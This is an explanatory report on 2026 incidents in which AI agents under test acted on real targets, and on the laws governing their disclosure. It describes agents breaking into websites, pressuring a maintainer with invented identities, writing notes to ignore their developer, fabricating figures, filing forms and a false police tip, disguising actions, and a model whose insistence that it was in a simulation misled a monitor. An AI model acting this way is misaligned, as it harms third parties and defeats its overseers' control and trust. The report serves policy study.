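The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. On the morning of 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations since 25 July, in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to pressure the maintainer of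 a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert. It told GitHub, which hosted the project, before publishing its report, and the two worked together to notify the users the agents had approached. The incident was public by 4 August, a week after AISI discovered it.

The agents did not escape, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access. AISI admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider this choice as models became more capable. As the originating institution, AISI could have lost some of its reputation by publishing, but it had less to lose than Anthropic or OpenAI would have had because it doesn't sell the models.

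Irregular, OpenAI's outside testing partner, found another case. OpenAI models that accidentally had internet access during an exercise had broken into a real website with the same name as the exercise's fictional company. OpenAI announced this on 4 August, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

A model from a third developer, Meta, also hacked a real company during a safety test, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. It is hard to compare developers by the number of incidents they have announced, because Anthropic did not know about any of its first three until it searched its old transcripts. A developer that has never made such a search may have had incidents it doesn't know about.

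People outside a company can also alert it to problems it has missed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a risk report in which Anthropic disclosed the missing filters. Anthropic had not considered the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models in its February report, and it now rates the risk its models posed at that time as low instead of very low. A second failure on the same platforms, involving a few contractors at data-labelling companies, emerged after an outside tip in April 2026. Anthropic concluded that the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about. That conclusion also applies to testing, although neither failure was an escape from a test.

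### OpenAI's voluntary deadlines

On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from October 2025 (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*). OpenAI found 27 notes that an unreleased model had written to itself that included directions to ignore its developer's messages. Another model used leaked access keys to look for company earnings, failed to find them and made up the figures. Models also uploaded files to public websites without asking the user. OpenAI could easily have kept most of these incidents to itself, since outsiders were unlikely to trace them.

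At the same time, OpenAI announced a procedure for future cases. Any employee may flag a suspected incident, and the safety and alignment teams then review it and assign it to one of three tracks.

| Track | Deadline for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | No fixed number of days |

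The deadlines come to roughly eight and 16 calendar days. OpenAI may issue an initial notice before an investigation is complete. It may also withhold details for legal or security reasons, or because of "responsible disclosure", the custom of giving a software maker time to fix a flaw before announcing it. Employees who favor disclosing an incident but are overruled by colleagues can take the matter to senior leadership.

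The break-in at Hugging Face was complex and involved third parties, so under this policy it would probably have gone on the track with no fixed deadline. The deadlines are therefore firmest for incidents that stayed inside the company. Some of this flexibility is justified because announcing an unrepaired flaw can help criminals use it. But OpenAI could have set a deadline for the initial notice, which need not describe the flaw.

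A deadline can start only once somebody flags a case. On 27 June the staff on call saw agents exchanging messages they should not have been able to send, but did not think it serious enough to stop the test. Under the new procedure the staff could have flagged it, but they would first have had to recognise that it mattered.

### The visa forms and the false police tip

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several less severe kinds of incident, including models submitting sensitive forms on real websites. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic had briefed the White House and notified each agency. It did not name the organisations, explaining that they had asked it not to and that naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems, but two of the names still became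 public.

*Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that Claude agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website, apparently because practice versions of the site had failed to load. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one application to May and the other 19 to August, and adds that officials had not processed any of them when they came to light. The August applications came after Anthropic had announced its first three incidents. Those incidents had led the company to examine its hacking exercises closely, but a model can also cause trouble during a test of ordinary office work.

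The other was the Philadelphia Police Department. On 18 July a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came across a police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model's instructions forbade it to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

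Anthropic found Claude's false tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on 7 October and published its report two days later. The police then found the tip in their own records. The website had marked it as spam and nobody had investigated it, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

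The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". They said that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and that technology companies must do everything necessary to keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. Anthropic said that the cases it had found had minimal real-world effects, and that most came from "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. It said it was changing Claude's training. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

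Late detection accounted for 72 of the 81 days before the police heard about the tip. The transcript existed throughout, but nobody at Anthropic had recognised what was in it. In the large search it announced on 9 September, the company was looking for cases as serious as the break-ins, so a single web form may not have stood out.

The other nine days are harder to excuse. The log would have shown which site had received the tip, so Anthropic probably knew at once whom to call. It may have spent the time looking for similar cases and preparing to contact several agencies together. But if the tip had reached a detective, the police might have pursued a false lead for nine more days. They could not have discovered the truth themselves, because the tip appeared to come from a member of the public.

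The White House reacted by telling AI companies to immediately disclose unauthorised behaviour by their agents. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) calls this a requirement, and Cross quotes the White House calling it "not optional", but these descriptions don't settle whether it is legally binding.

### How long did each stage take?

| Incident (all dates 2026) | Happened | Detected | Traced | Notified | Made public |
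|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July (Hugging Face); 19 July (OpenAI) | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July (the break-in); 21 July (its source) |
| Claude models, first three incidents | From April | 23–30 July | 23–30 July | Late July, with one organisation still to reach | 30 July |
| Claude model, fourth incident | January | August | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
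| AISI's tests of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–28 July | 28 July | 28 July | By 4 August | By 4 August |
| Visa applications | May and August | Unclear | Unclear | By 9 October | 9 October |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

In most of these cases, the developer or tester discovered the incident and its source at almost the same time, because a transcript shows both what happened and which model did it. The exception was the break-in at Hugging Face, which the company noticed without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI had the transcripts but learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face announced it.

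Late detection accounts for nearly all of the longest delays. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, although Anthropic had the transcript throughout. Anthropic found its first three incidents only after a competitor's announcement, and the fourth because it had agreed to share records with outsiders. AISI detected its incident within three days because a general security alarm went off.

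Better monitoring could shorten these delays. Anthropic tried several new monitors on the transcripts of its break-ins, and the ones that can watch and block a model live caught the behaviour reliably. But another type, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's insistence that it was in a simulation led the monitor to the same conclusion.

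### Relying on the companies' word

In its letter, Casar's office complained that Anthropic had not given members of Congress the information they had requested, and called this "deeply concerning". The office also asked whether the company would publish a complete timeline of its first three incidents, the results of its experiments and METR's findings in full. Anthropic published many of the experimental results in its September report.

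METR has counted 44 cases in which leading companies' agents acted against their users' wishes, escaped from a test or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists a case from as early as April 2026, in which a version of Claude reportedly posted details of a way out of its test environment on public websites. METR wants more than voluntary reports, and proposes that companies track such incidents systematically and that independent researchers lead or review the investigations of the worst ones, with permission to run the models and analyse the training data.

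The companies reply that they already disclose more than they are required to. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that there was no industry-wide framework with explicit disclosure standards, so OpenAI was disclosing voluntarily and hoped to inform future rules. The company also says that under its procedure it leans towards publishing incidents even when their importance is uncertain, and that it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators.

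Anthropic has released the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so outside researchers can test the company's interpretation. Anthropic's agreement with METR is also broader than OpenAI's was. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended, covers transcripts from outside the incident period, and allows employees to share confidential information.

The companies made real concessions in these disclosures, which include a good deal that embarrasses them. But if a company decides what to search for and which results to publish, it can be honest in everything it says and still leave out something important. OpenAI voluntarily published the six smaller incidents in September, and nobody outside the company knows how many others its staff considered.

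Victims can check part of a developer's account of an incident. Hugging Face had its own evidence of the break-in, and the Philadelphia police found the false tip in their records, but neither could check when the developer first knew. The companies themselves supplied those dates, 20 July for OpenAI and 28 September for Anthropic. An investigator would need to read internal messages and alerts, and question the staff who received them, to confirm the dates. OpenAI kept its own investigation outside METR's review. Anthropic's agreement lets METR speak to employees, so METR could at least ask them when they first knew.

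## What does the law require AI developers to report?

The law clearly required OpenAI and Anthropic to report few, if any, of the incidents they disclosed in 2026. California has had a reporting law for frontier developers since January, but state officials said the break-in at Hugging Face fell below its threshold. OpenAI notified the European Union, whose rules carry much larger fines, though it may not have had to. In October the White House began to demand immediate disclosure, but Congress has passed no general law requiring it.

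### The state laws

California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) all require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". The three laws define the term identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI. It covers four kinds of event:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a person dies or is injured as a result.
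- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The laws reserve this term for risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

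In California, the developer must report the incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report needs little more than the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that reporting to the state does not inform the public. The law exempts the reports from public records requests, and the office will publish only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027. The law also does not require a developer to tell the victim. The Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) gives the maximum fine as $1 million per violation.

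New York will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, but its law doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 probably doesn't bind anyone yet either, because Illinois laws normally take effect no earlier than the January after they pass.

California's high threshold was a political compromise. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. That bill would have required developers to report a wider range of events within 72 hours, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Newsom signed Wiener's second bill after industry opposition had softened it. Wiener told KQED that he still thinks the law is strong but that more work remains.

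### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act uses a different term, "serious incident", for an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must report these incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

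The Act does not specify how many days companies have to report an incident, but a voluntary code of practice does. Companies that sign the code, as OpenAI did in 2025, agree to report disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within 15. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved.

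| Law | Who must hear | Deadline | Maximum fine | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No, starts January 2027 |
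| EU AI Act | AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes; fines possible since August 2026 |

A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would risk a penalty of up to $600 million in the EU for failing to report an incident, but at most $1 million in California.

These deadlines start only after somebody notices the incident. For Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police, a stricter deadline could have shortened only the last nine of the 81 days.

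### Did California's law cover the break-in at Hugging Face?

The break-in killed or injured no one and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena therefore ruled out the three categories that require actual harm. That left the deception category, which has several conditions that must all be met.

This part of the law applies only if the models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. They got round OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which could count as deception. But they may just have used every means they could find to complete the task, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. In August METR found that agents had disguised some of their actions, which makes deception easier to argue now.

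The deception must also have happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports their reading, because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test whether its models could carry out cyberattacks inside a closed environment, not whether they would deceive its staff or attack a real company. KQED's reading would let a developer avoid reporting almost any deception during a test.

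The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. The incident must have demonstrated a materially increased risk of mass injury or billion-dollar damage. Arnold and Llerena accept that models which can hack on their own could do more harm, but point out that most improvements in AI also increase the potential for harm. A break-in that causes no injuries and limited financial damage falls far short of that scale.

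There is a reasonable case on the other side. California's definition of catastrophic risk lists ways a model might cause a disaster, including by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and by evading its developer's control. OpenAI's models did both. But the definition also requires the potential harm to be enormous, and the break-in alone does not show that these models could have caused that much harm.

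According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, California's officials concluded that the incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting. Their reading is defensible, but a developer has to decide whether its model was deceptive, and how strongly the incident points to a future catastrophe, before it has any duty to report. Arnold and Llerena argue that a reporting law is supposed to produce the information needed to answer such questions.

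California would also have learned little from a mandatory report. OpenAI traced the break-in on 20 July, so a 15-day deadline would have fallen on about 4 August. By then OpenAI had published more than the short description the law requires. Arnold and Llerena wanted to know how hard the test environment was to escape, what the models' instructions were, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. OpenAI answered some of these questions in its August report, but California could not have required the answers under its reporting rules.

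### Did OpenAI have to notify the EU?

OpenAI notified EU authorities about the break-in at Hugging Face, according to GovAI. The argument that EU law required this is stronger than the argument under California law, but still uncertain. The code of practice sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, and the incident fits that description well. It fits the Act's own definition of a serious incident less well, because Hugging Face is hardly critical infrastructure and nobody was hurt. If the intruder had taken Europeans' personal data, the break-in might count as a breach of rules that protect fundamental rights, but the known losses were a limited set of internal datasets and service credentials.

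The Act also does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI had not released at least one of the models involved. This exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so lawyers could argue about whether it covers a test that escapes onto the internet.

A separate notice is even harder to explain as a legal duty. On 7 September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over and filled with messages. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), a training company's analysis, found no clear match with the Act's definition of a serious incident. Nobody had died, infrastructure had kept running, and no account suggested serious property damage.

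OpenAI may have reported the wiki because it had little to lose by doing so. The code states that "reporting of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing". Hennis suggests that OpenAI would also have looked inconsistent if it had relied on a narrow reading of the law just after saying it needed to disclose more. The threat of a fine worth 3% of turnover is another plausible motive, since a company that is unsure whether an incident qualifies loses much less by reporting it than by risking the fine.

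The Commission did not say when the report arrived or which article OpenAI filed it under, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the "without undue delay" standard. The wiki activity dated from the spring, and Hennis cites an earlier Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks before saying anything publicly.

The code also covers near misses, which the Act never mentions. Signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks. If near misses suggest that the risks have become unacceptable, signatories must reassess their safety framework or update their report on the model. But the code does not require them to report a near miss to the AI Office as a serious incident.

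### The White House's demand

On 9 October, the day Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, a new White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force told AI developers that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) described the demand as a rare effort by the Trump administration to exert more power over AI companies.

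*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports a warning from the task force's leaders that delayed notification and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gives it until 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is to build a system through which developers can warn the government of breaches, hacks and similar events. According to a White House account of the meeting, the members did not discuss any new laws or rules.

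A developer that ignores the demand would therefore risk the government's displeasure more than a specific penalty. The month before, Merken and Scarcella had found that no federal law generally requires AI companies to disclose dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Some older laws can still apply. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that hides known dangers while advertising its product as safe.

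Every state also requires companies to tell people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. If a developer's model breaks into another company's systems, that duty can fall on the company that was breached, which may have to explain the breach to its customers before the developer has told it what happened.

### Control incidents and near misses

On 16 October three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate advanced AI agents. The agencies were NIST (which sets technical standards), the NSA (an intelligence agency) and CISA (which defends civilian computer networks). Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines an incident much more broadly than the state laws do.

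A control incident happens when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit limits its operator has set, or the operator's ability to oversee it. Nobody outside the developer has to be affected. "Uninstructed" excludes actions that an attacker has tricked the agent into taking. An unauthorised payment or message to an outsider can count, even if the agent didn't hack anything.

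A near miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. It would be a near miss if an engineer connected a test environment to the internet by mistake and a colleague noticed before any agent used the connection. In Anthropic's hacking exercises, agents did use such a connection, so that was a control incident.

The table below applies the three definitions to incidents from 2026. The entries are interpretations, not official decisions, except for California's view of the Hugging Face break-in.

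| Incident | Critical safety incident (California) | Serious incident (EU) | Control incident (federal guidance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | No, according to state officials | Arguable | Yes |
| OpenAI agents exchange messages in a test, 27 June | No | No | Probably |
| Claude submits visa applications | No | Unlikely | Probably |
| Claude sends a false tip to the police | No | Unlikely | Arguable, since its instructions did not rule out submitting forms |

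The messages of 27 June are the best argument for the broader definition, because they broke a control but harmed nobody. If the federal practices had existed and OpenAI's staff had recognised what the messages meant, the company could have notified the government two weeks before the break-in began.

The last three of the ten practices concern disclosure: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Others include retaining evidence and verifying that containment works before restarting an agent. Hoefer (2026) notes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the guidance also calls for tamper-resistant logs and a root-cause analysis of each incident. The agencies left a common severity scale for later work, so each developer still has to decide which actions are "significant".

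The federal guidance is voluntary, so a developer that ignores it breaks no law. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objected in December that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. Victims need the information most urgently, but the federal practices only encourage developers to coordinate with them.

### What followed

On 2 November NIST published the findings of a May workshop on AI incidents, which more than 400 people attended. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the agency's future work includes updating its general guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, the businesses that deploy their models, and users.

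According to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026), the task force met again on 12 November, and Michael described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents. The members also discussed how banks, energy companies and emergency services could report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. These organisations would report as victims, unlike developers, who report what their own models have done.

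The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported an unnamed official's further account of the meeting in *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026). The official said that the task force had urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months or longer, to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents. The official said the task force had also told the agencies that their old standards for taking action over cybersecurity incidents might be outdated and could discourage companies from sharing information.

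If the account is right, the task force moved from threatening developers to offering them something like a safe harbour in about a month. Threats and safe harbours can work together, as in Kaplow and Shavell's model of self-reporting. But agencies had only received advice, and EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) emphasised that the members had discussed possible approaches but not adopted a rule or a new legal protection.

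The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some legal claims when they share information about cyber threats with one another or with the government. It expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it.

Congress is also considering bills that would create a federal duty to report. RadarFirst, a compliance software company, describes one of them, the FRONTIER Act, as a bipartisan bill that covers reporting of serious incidents and independent evaluation. Another would require companies to report dangerous behaviour by AI systems, such as attempts to evade human oversight.

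### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September 2026 Zaheed Kara of GovAI proposed seven changes to the state and EU rules. Two of them would extend the reporting requirements to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation or a company's internal use. Most of the incidents OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 began in one of those three settings.

Arnold and Llerena want a similar change for a different reason. Developers usually have stronger models than the public can use, and they may run them with fewer safeguards. If the law focuses on released products, the government learns about the most capable models last. Arnold and Llerena would make reporting depend on whether an incident is likely to change what the government or the public knows about the risks. An unexpected event, a sign of advanced ability in biology or hacking, or a security failure could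 each be enough.

In its brief, GovAI also calls for more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to whoever is running it, and for rules on which data developers must preserve, so that incidents are easier to reconstruct. Neither Hugging Face nor the Philadelphia police could tell at first whose agent had reached them, and Anthropic found its January incident only because it had kept the transcript.

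GovAI wants mandatory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Neither the EU nor California requires them, so OpenAI could set the limits of METR's review. Arnold and Llerena would give public authorities their own power to investigate, since officials often don't know which details they need until an incident has happened.

Developers would then have to plan how to fix the failure, officials would check that they had fixed it, and other companies would learn from it. GovAI also recommends piloting a safe harbour for candid, early reports. A pilot is sensible because nobody has shown how much protection a developer needs before it will report something embarrassing.

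### The objections

A developer can report an incident in a few sentences, but an independent investigation takes much more time and money. METR used about $400,000 worth of model access to study one incident, and engineers cannot repair systems while they are answering investigators' questions. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a developer send a simple notice at first and a full account once the emergency is over. Less urgent incidents could be grouped into regular reports that each cover several months.

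A flood of trivial reports is a more serious problem, especially if the law includes near misses. METR found disguised actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. If developers had to report each one to a regulator separately, one test could produce more reports than anyone would read. A law could avoid this by treating everything that happens in one test as a single incident and by setting a minimum severity for reporting. Arnold and Llerena also want regulators to be able to narrow the list of reportable events later, because an event that is new and worrying in 2026 may be well understood by 2028.

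Companies also worry about trade secrets. An investigator's report might reveal how a developer trains or tests its models, and GovAI wants rivals to learn from the report. Reports can leave out most such details and still be useful, and regulators can keep the full version confidential. But Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict officials from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of AI, because the federal government may be better able to act on that information.

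Security is a stronger reason to delay publication until a flaw is fixed, but not to delay notification. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, favours timely notification of "the right sets of actors". That is compatible with telling affected parties quickly and the public later.

The hardest objection is that reporting could expose companies to liability. As Hoefer explains, a candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. A victim's lawyer or a prosecutor would want the same facts. The EU code's statement that a report is not an admission gives limited protection, because a court can hold a company responsible based on the facts it reported, even if the company never described them as wrongdoing. A promise of leniency from federal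 regulators would not stop private lawsuits either.

Lawmakers could go further and bar victims from using the reports in court. That would probably produce franker reports, but victims would find it harder to prove their claims. It would be fairer to reduce fines for developers who report promptly, while leaving victims free to claim compensation.

A duty to report can also discourage developers from looking for problems, just as it can discourage laboratories from testing their staff. Arnold and Llerena therefore propose minimum requirements for developers' risk assessments.

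Most of these objections concern reports by developers, but other people can report too. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes systems that take information from users, victims and anyone else who knows of an incident. California's emergency office must accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public. Such reports could reveal incidents that a developer missed or did not disclose, although outsiders rarely see a company's internal tests.

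### Military and state developers

The laws leave out many of the developers with the most reason to keep secrets. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It does cover other public bodies, so a civilian government laboratory that released a very capable model in Europe would have the same duties as a company. The Act would apply only partly to a model sold to both armies and the public.

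American state laws can do little about the federal government's AI systems, because the US Constitution generally prevents states from regulating federal operations. The October practices could apply to a federal laboratory, since they are meant for any organisation that trains or evaluates highly capable agents. But they are voluntary, and the agencies that would receive the laboratory's reports belong to the same government. Soviet officers at Sverdlovsk were in a similar position in 1979, when the only authorities they answered to had their own reasons for secrecy.

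An incident could also originate at a federal agency that doesn't develop models. The NSA and a centre within the Commerce Department run voluntary tests of unreleased models, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news post by the software company Emergent. If a model escaped during such a test, the agency would hold the records, and the developer might not know enough to report anything. Britain's AISI published an account of its own testing incident within a week, but no law required it to.

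In China, rules in force since November 2025 require organisations that run computer networks to report serious cybersecurity incidents, in some cases within an hour. These rules cover harm to networks and data, so they would not require a report about an AI agent that ignored its instructions but caused no such harm. China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exclude organisations that develop models without offering them to the public, which leaves out military laboratories and much company testing.

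Because of these gaps, people outside a state developer's chain of command, including those harmed by an escaped model, have no legal right to hear about the escape. State developers may still report incidents internally, since a military laboratory may have strict duties to tell its superiors, and secret rules may exist.

### When an incident crosses a border

No treaty requires a government to warn another country that an AI incident has reached it. For disease, the International Health Regulations at least require states to notify WHO. AI agents can reach a computer in another country within seconds, but any duty to tell people there depends on domestic laws, which vary and leave gaps.

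The EU partly avoids the problem by placing the duty on the company. Developers that offer a highly capable model in Europe must report serious incidents to the AI Office, even if they are based elsewhere. The Commission therefore received a report from an American company about a German wiki without the US government having to pass it on. The arrangement would not help if the model were unreleased or belonged to a foreign military.

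The EU can share information with other governments, but nothing guarantees that it will. Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements with them. Arnold and Llerena want the United States to use this provision because the AI Office may soon learn things that matter to American security. California's law lets officials pass incident reports to other parts of the state government and to the federal government, but it does not provide for sharing them with foreign governments.

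Shared notice would also require some agreement on what to report. An event can be a control incident in Washington without being a critical safety incident in California or a serious incident in Brussels. Governments and experts are still discussing more basic questions. Closed sessions at a meeting described by The Future Society (2026) aimed partly to build a common understanding of which AI risks are unacceptable.

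On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate common principles on AI, called the "Manchester Compact". The Compact would cover disclosure of risks and incidents, human oversight, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, so British developers may have no specific duty to report for some time.

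The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, so the compact could bring together governments whose reporting rules now have little in common. It could also apply to those governments' own laboratories, which no domestic reporting law fully covers. How much it improved disclosure would depend heavily on whether members agreed to notify one another about incidents in military and other state systems, or only to make their companies report.

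## How far does the laboratory precedent apply to AI developers?

The laboratory precedent applies well to a developer's duty to tell the organisations its models have affected. Outsiders often find an AI incident harder to notice and trace than an infection, so they depend even more on the developer to tell them. The precedent applies less well to immediate public warnings, because a developer can usually switch its model off and its tests can produce thousands of minor events for each one that matters.

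### Who makes the comparison, and why

Before any of the 2026 incidents, Anthropic had loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on the US biosafety levels, according to Fortune (2025). The AI Safety Levels set stricter precautions for more dangerous models, and Claude Opus 4 was the first Claude model at level 3. However, biosafety levels cover how to handle a pathogen and don't specify whom to tell if it escapes.

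Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, groups frontier AI with nuclear power, aviation and risky life-science research because a disaster in any of these fields could kill thousands of people in a short time. Ortega concludes that the American reporting rules in the other three fields, including NIH's guidelines and the Select Agent Program, are promising templates for AI.

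Under this proposal, a developer would write a "national security case" before releasing a model, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk of, say, a large cyberattack. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in the argument. Suppose the developer had claimed that its model could not help someone without security training find and exploit flaws in realistic software. If such a person did so with the model's help, the developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours of finding out, even if nobody had been attacked. The agency could investigate the cause and require all relevant developers to improve their security.

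Unlike most of California's categories, the definition doesn't require deaths. But it covers only models that the public can use, and most of the 2026 incidents began in testing. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use too. The argument also rests on how bad the worst disaster could be. That is a good reason to want reports, but it doesn't show that rules written for laboratories would make software companies report incidents.

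The political version of the laboratory comparison is simpler, and people who draw it disagree about what to do next. The newsletter *OpenAI's Lab Leak* used the phrase "lab leak" the day after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in at Hugging Face. In August Joe Borelli, a former minority leader of the New York City Council, compared AI development with gain-of-function research in the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let’s not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026). Borelli wants the government to make companies report incidents rather than rely on their goodwill, but he rejects anything as drastic as the funding ban on gain-of-function work. According to Klonick's *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI likened frontier models to biological weapons and renewed calls for an international ban on superintelligent AI.

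Accidents in AI-assisted biological experiments would themselves be laboratory accidents, so the case for reporting them doesn't depend on an analogy. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* predicts that AI will let more people attempt ambitious biological experiments, including some who lack proper safety training, and that accidents may increase. It proposes a central registry of incidents and near misses in such work, built on existing systems such as the Select Agent Program.

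### Rasmussen's satire

On 20 October 2026, in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons*, the virologist Angela Rasmussen retold the year's AI incidents as if virologists had caused them. "Lab 1" leaks one virus into a competing laboratory and another into Europe, and discloses this only because its infected competitors are about to report it. "Lab 2" also has leaks, and boasts of engineering viruses so dangerous that only a few other laboratories may know about them. After each episode an imagined member of the public demands a little more, starting with an investigation, then stricter regulation, then outside oversight, and finally an end to self-regulation.

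She argues that people would never tolerate from virologists what they tolerate from AI companies. She writes that institutions, local authorities, national governments and sometimes international bodies regulate virology, and that virologists "are not allowed to take catastrophic risks". In the subtitle she criticises people who say virologists can't be trusted to regulate themselves, so the piece is partly a defence of her profession.

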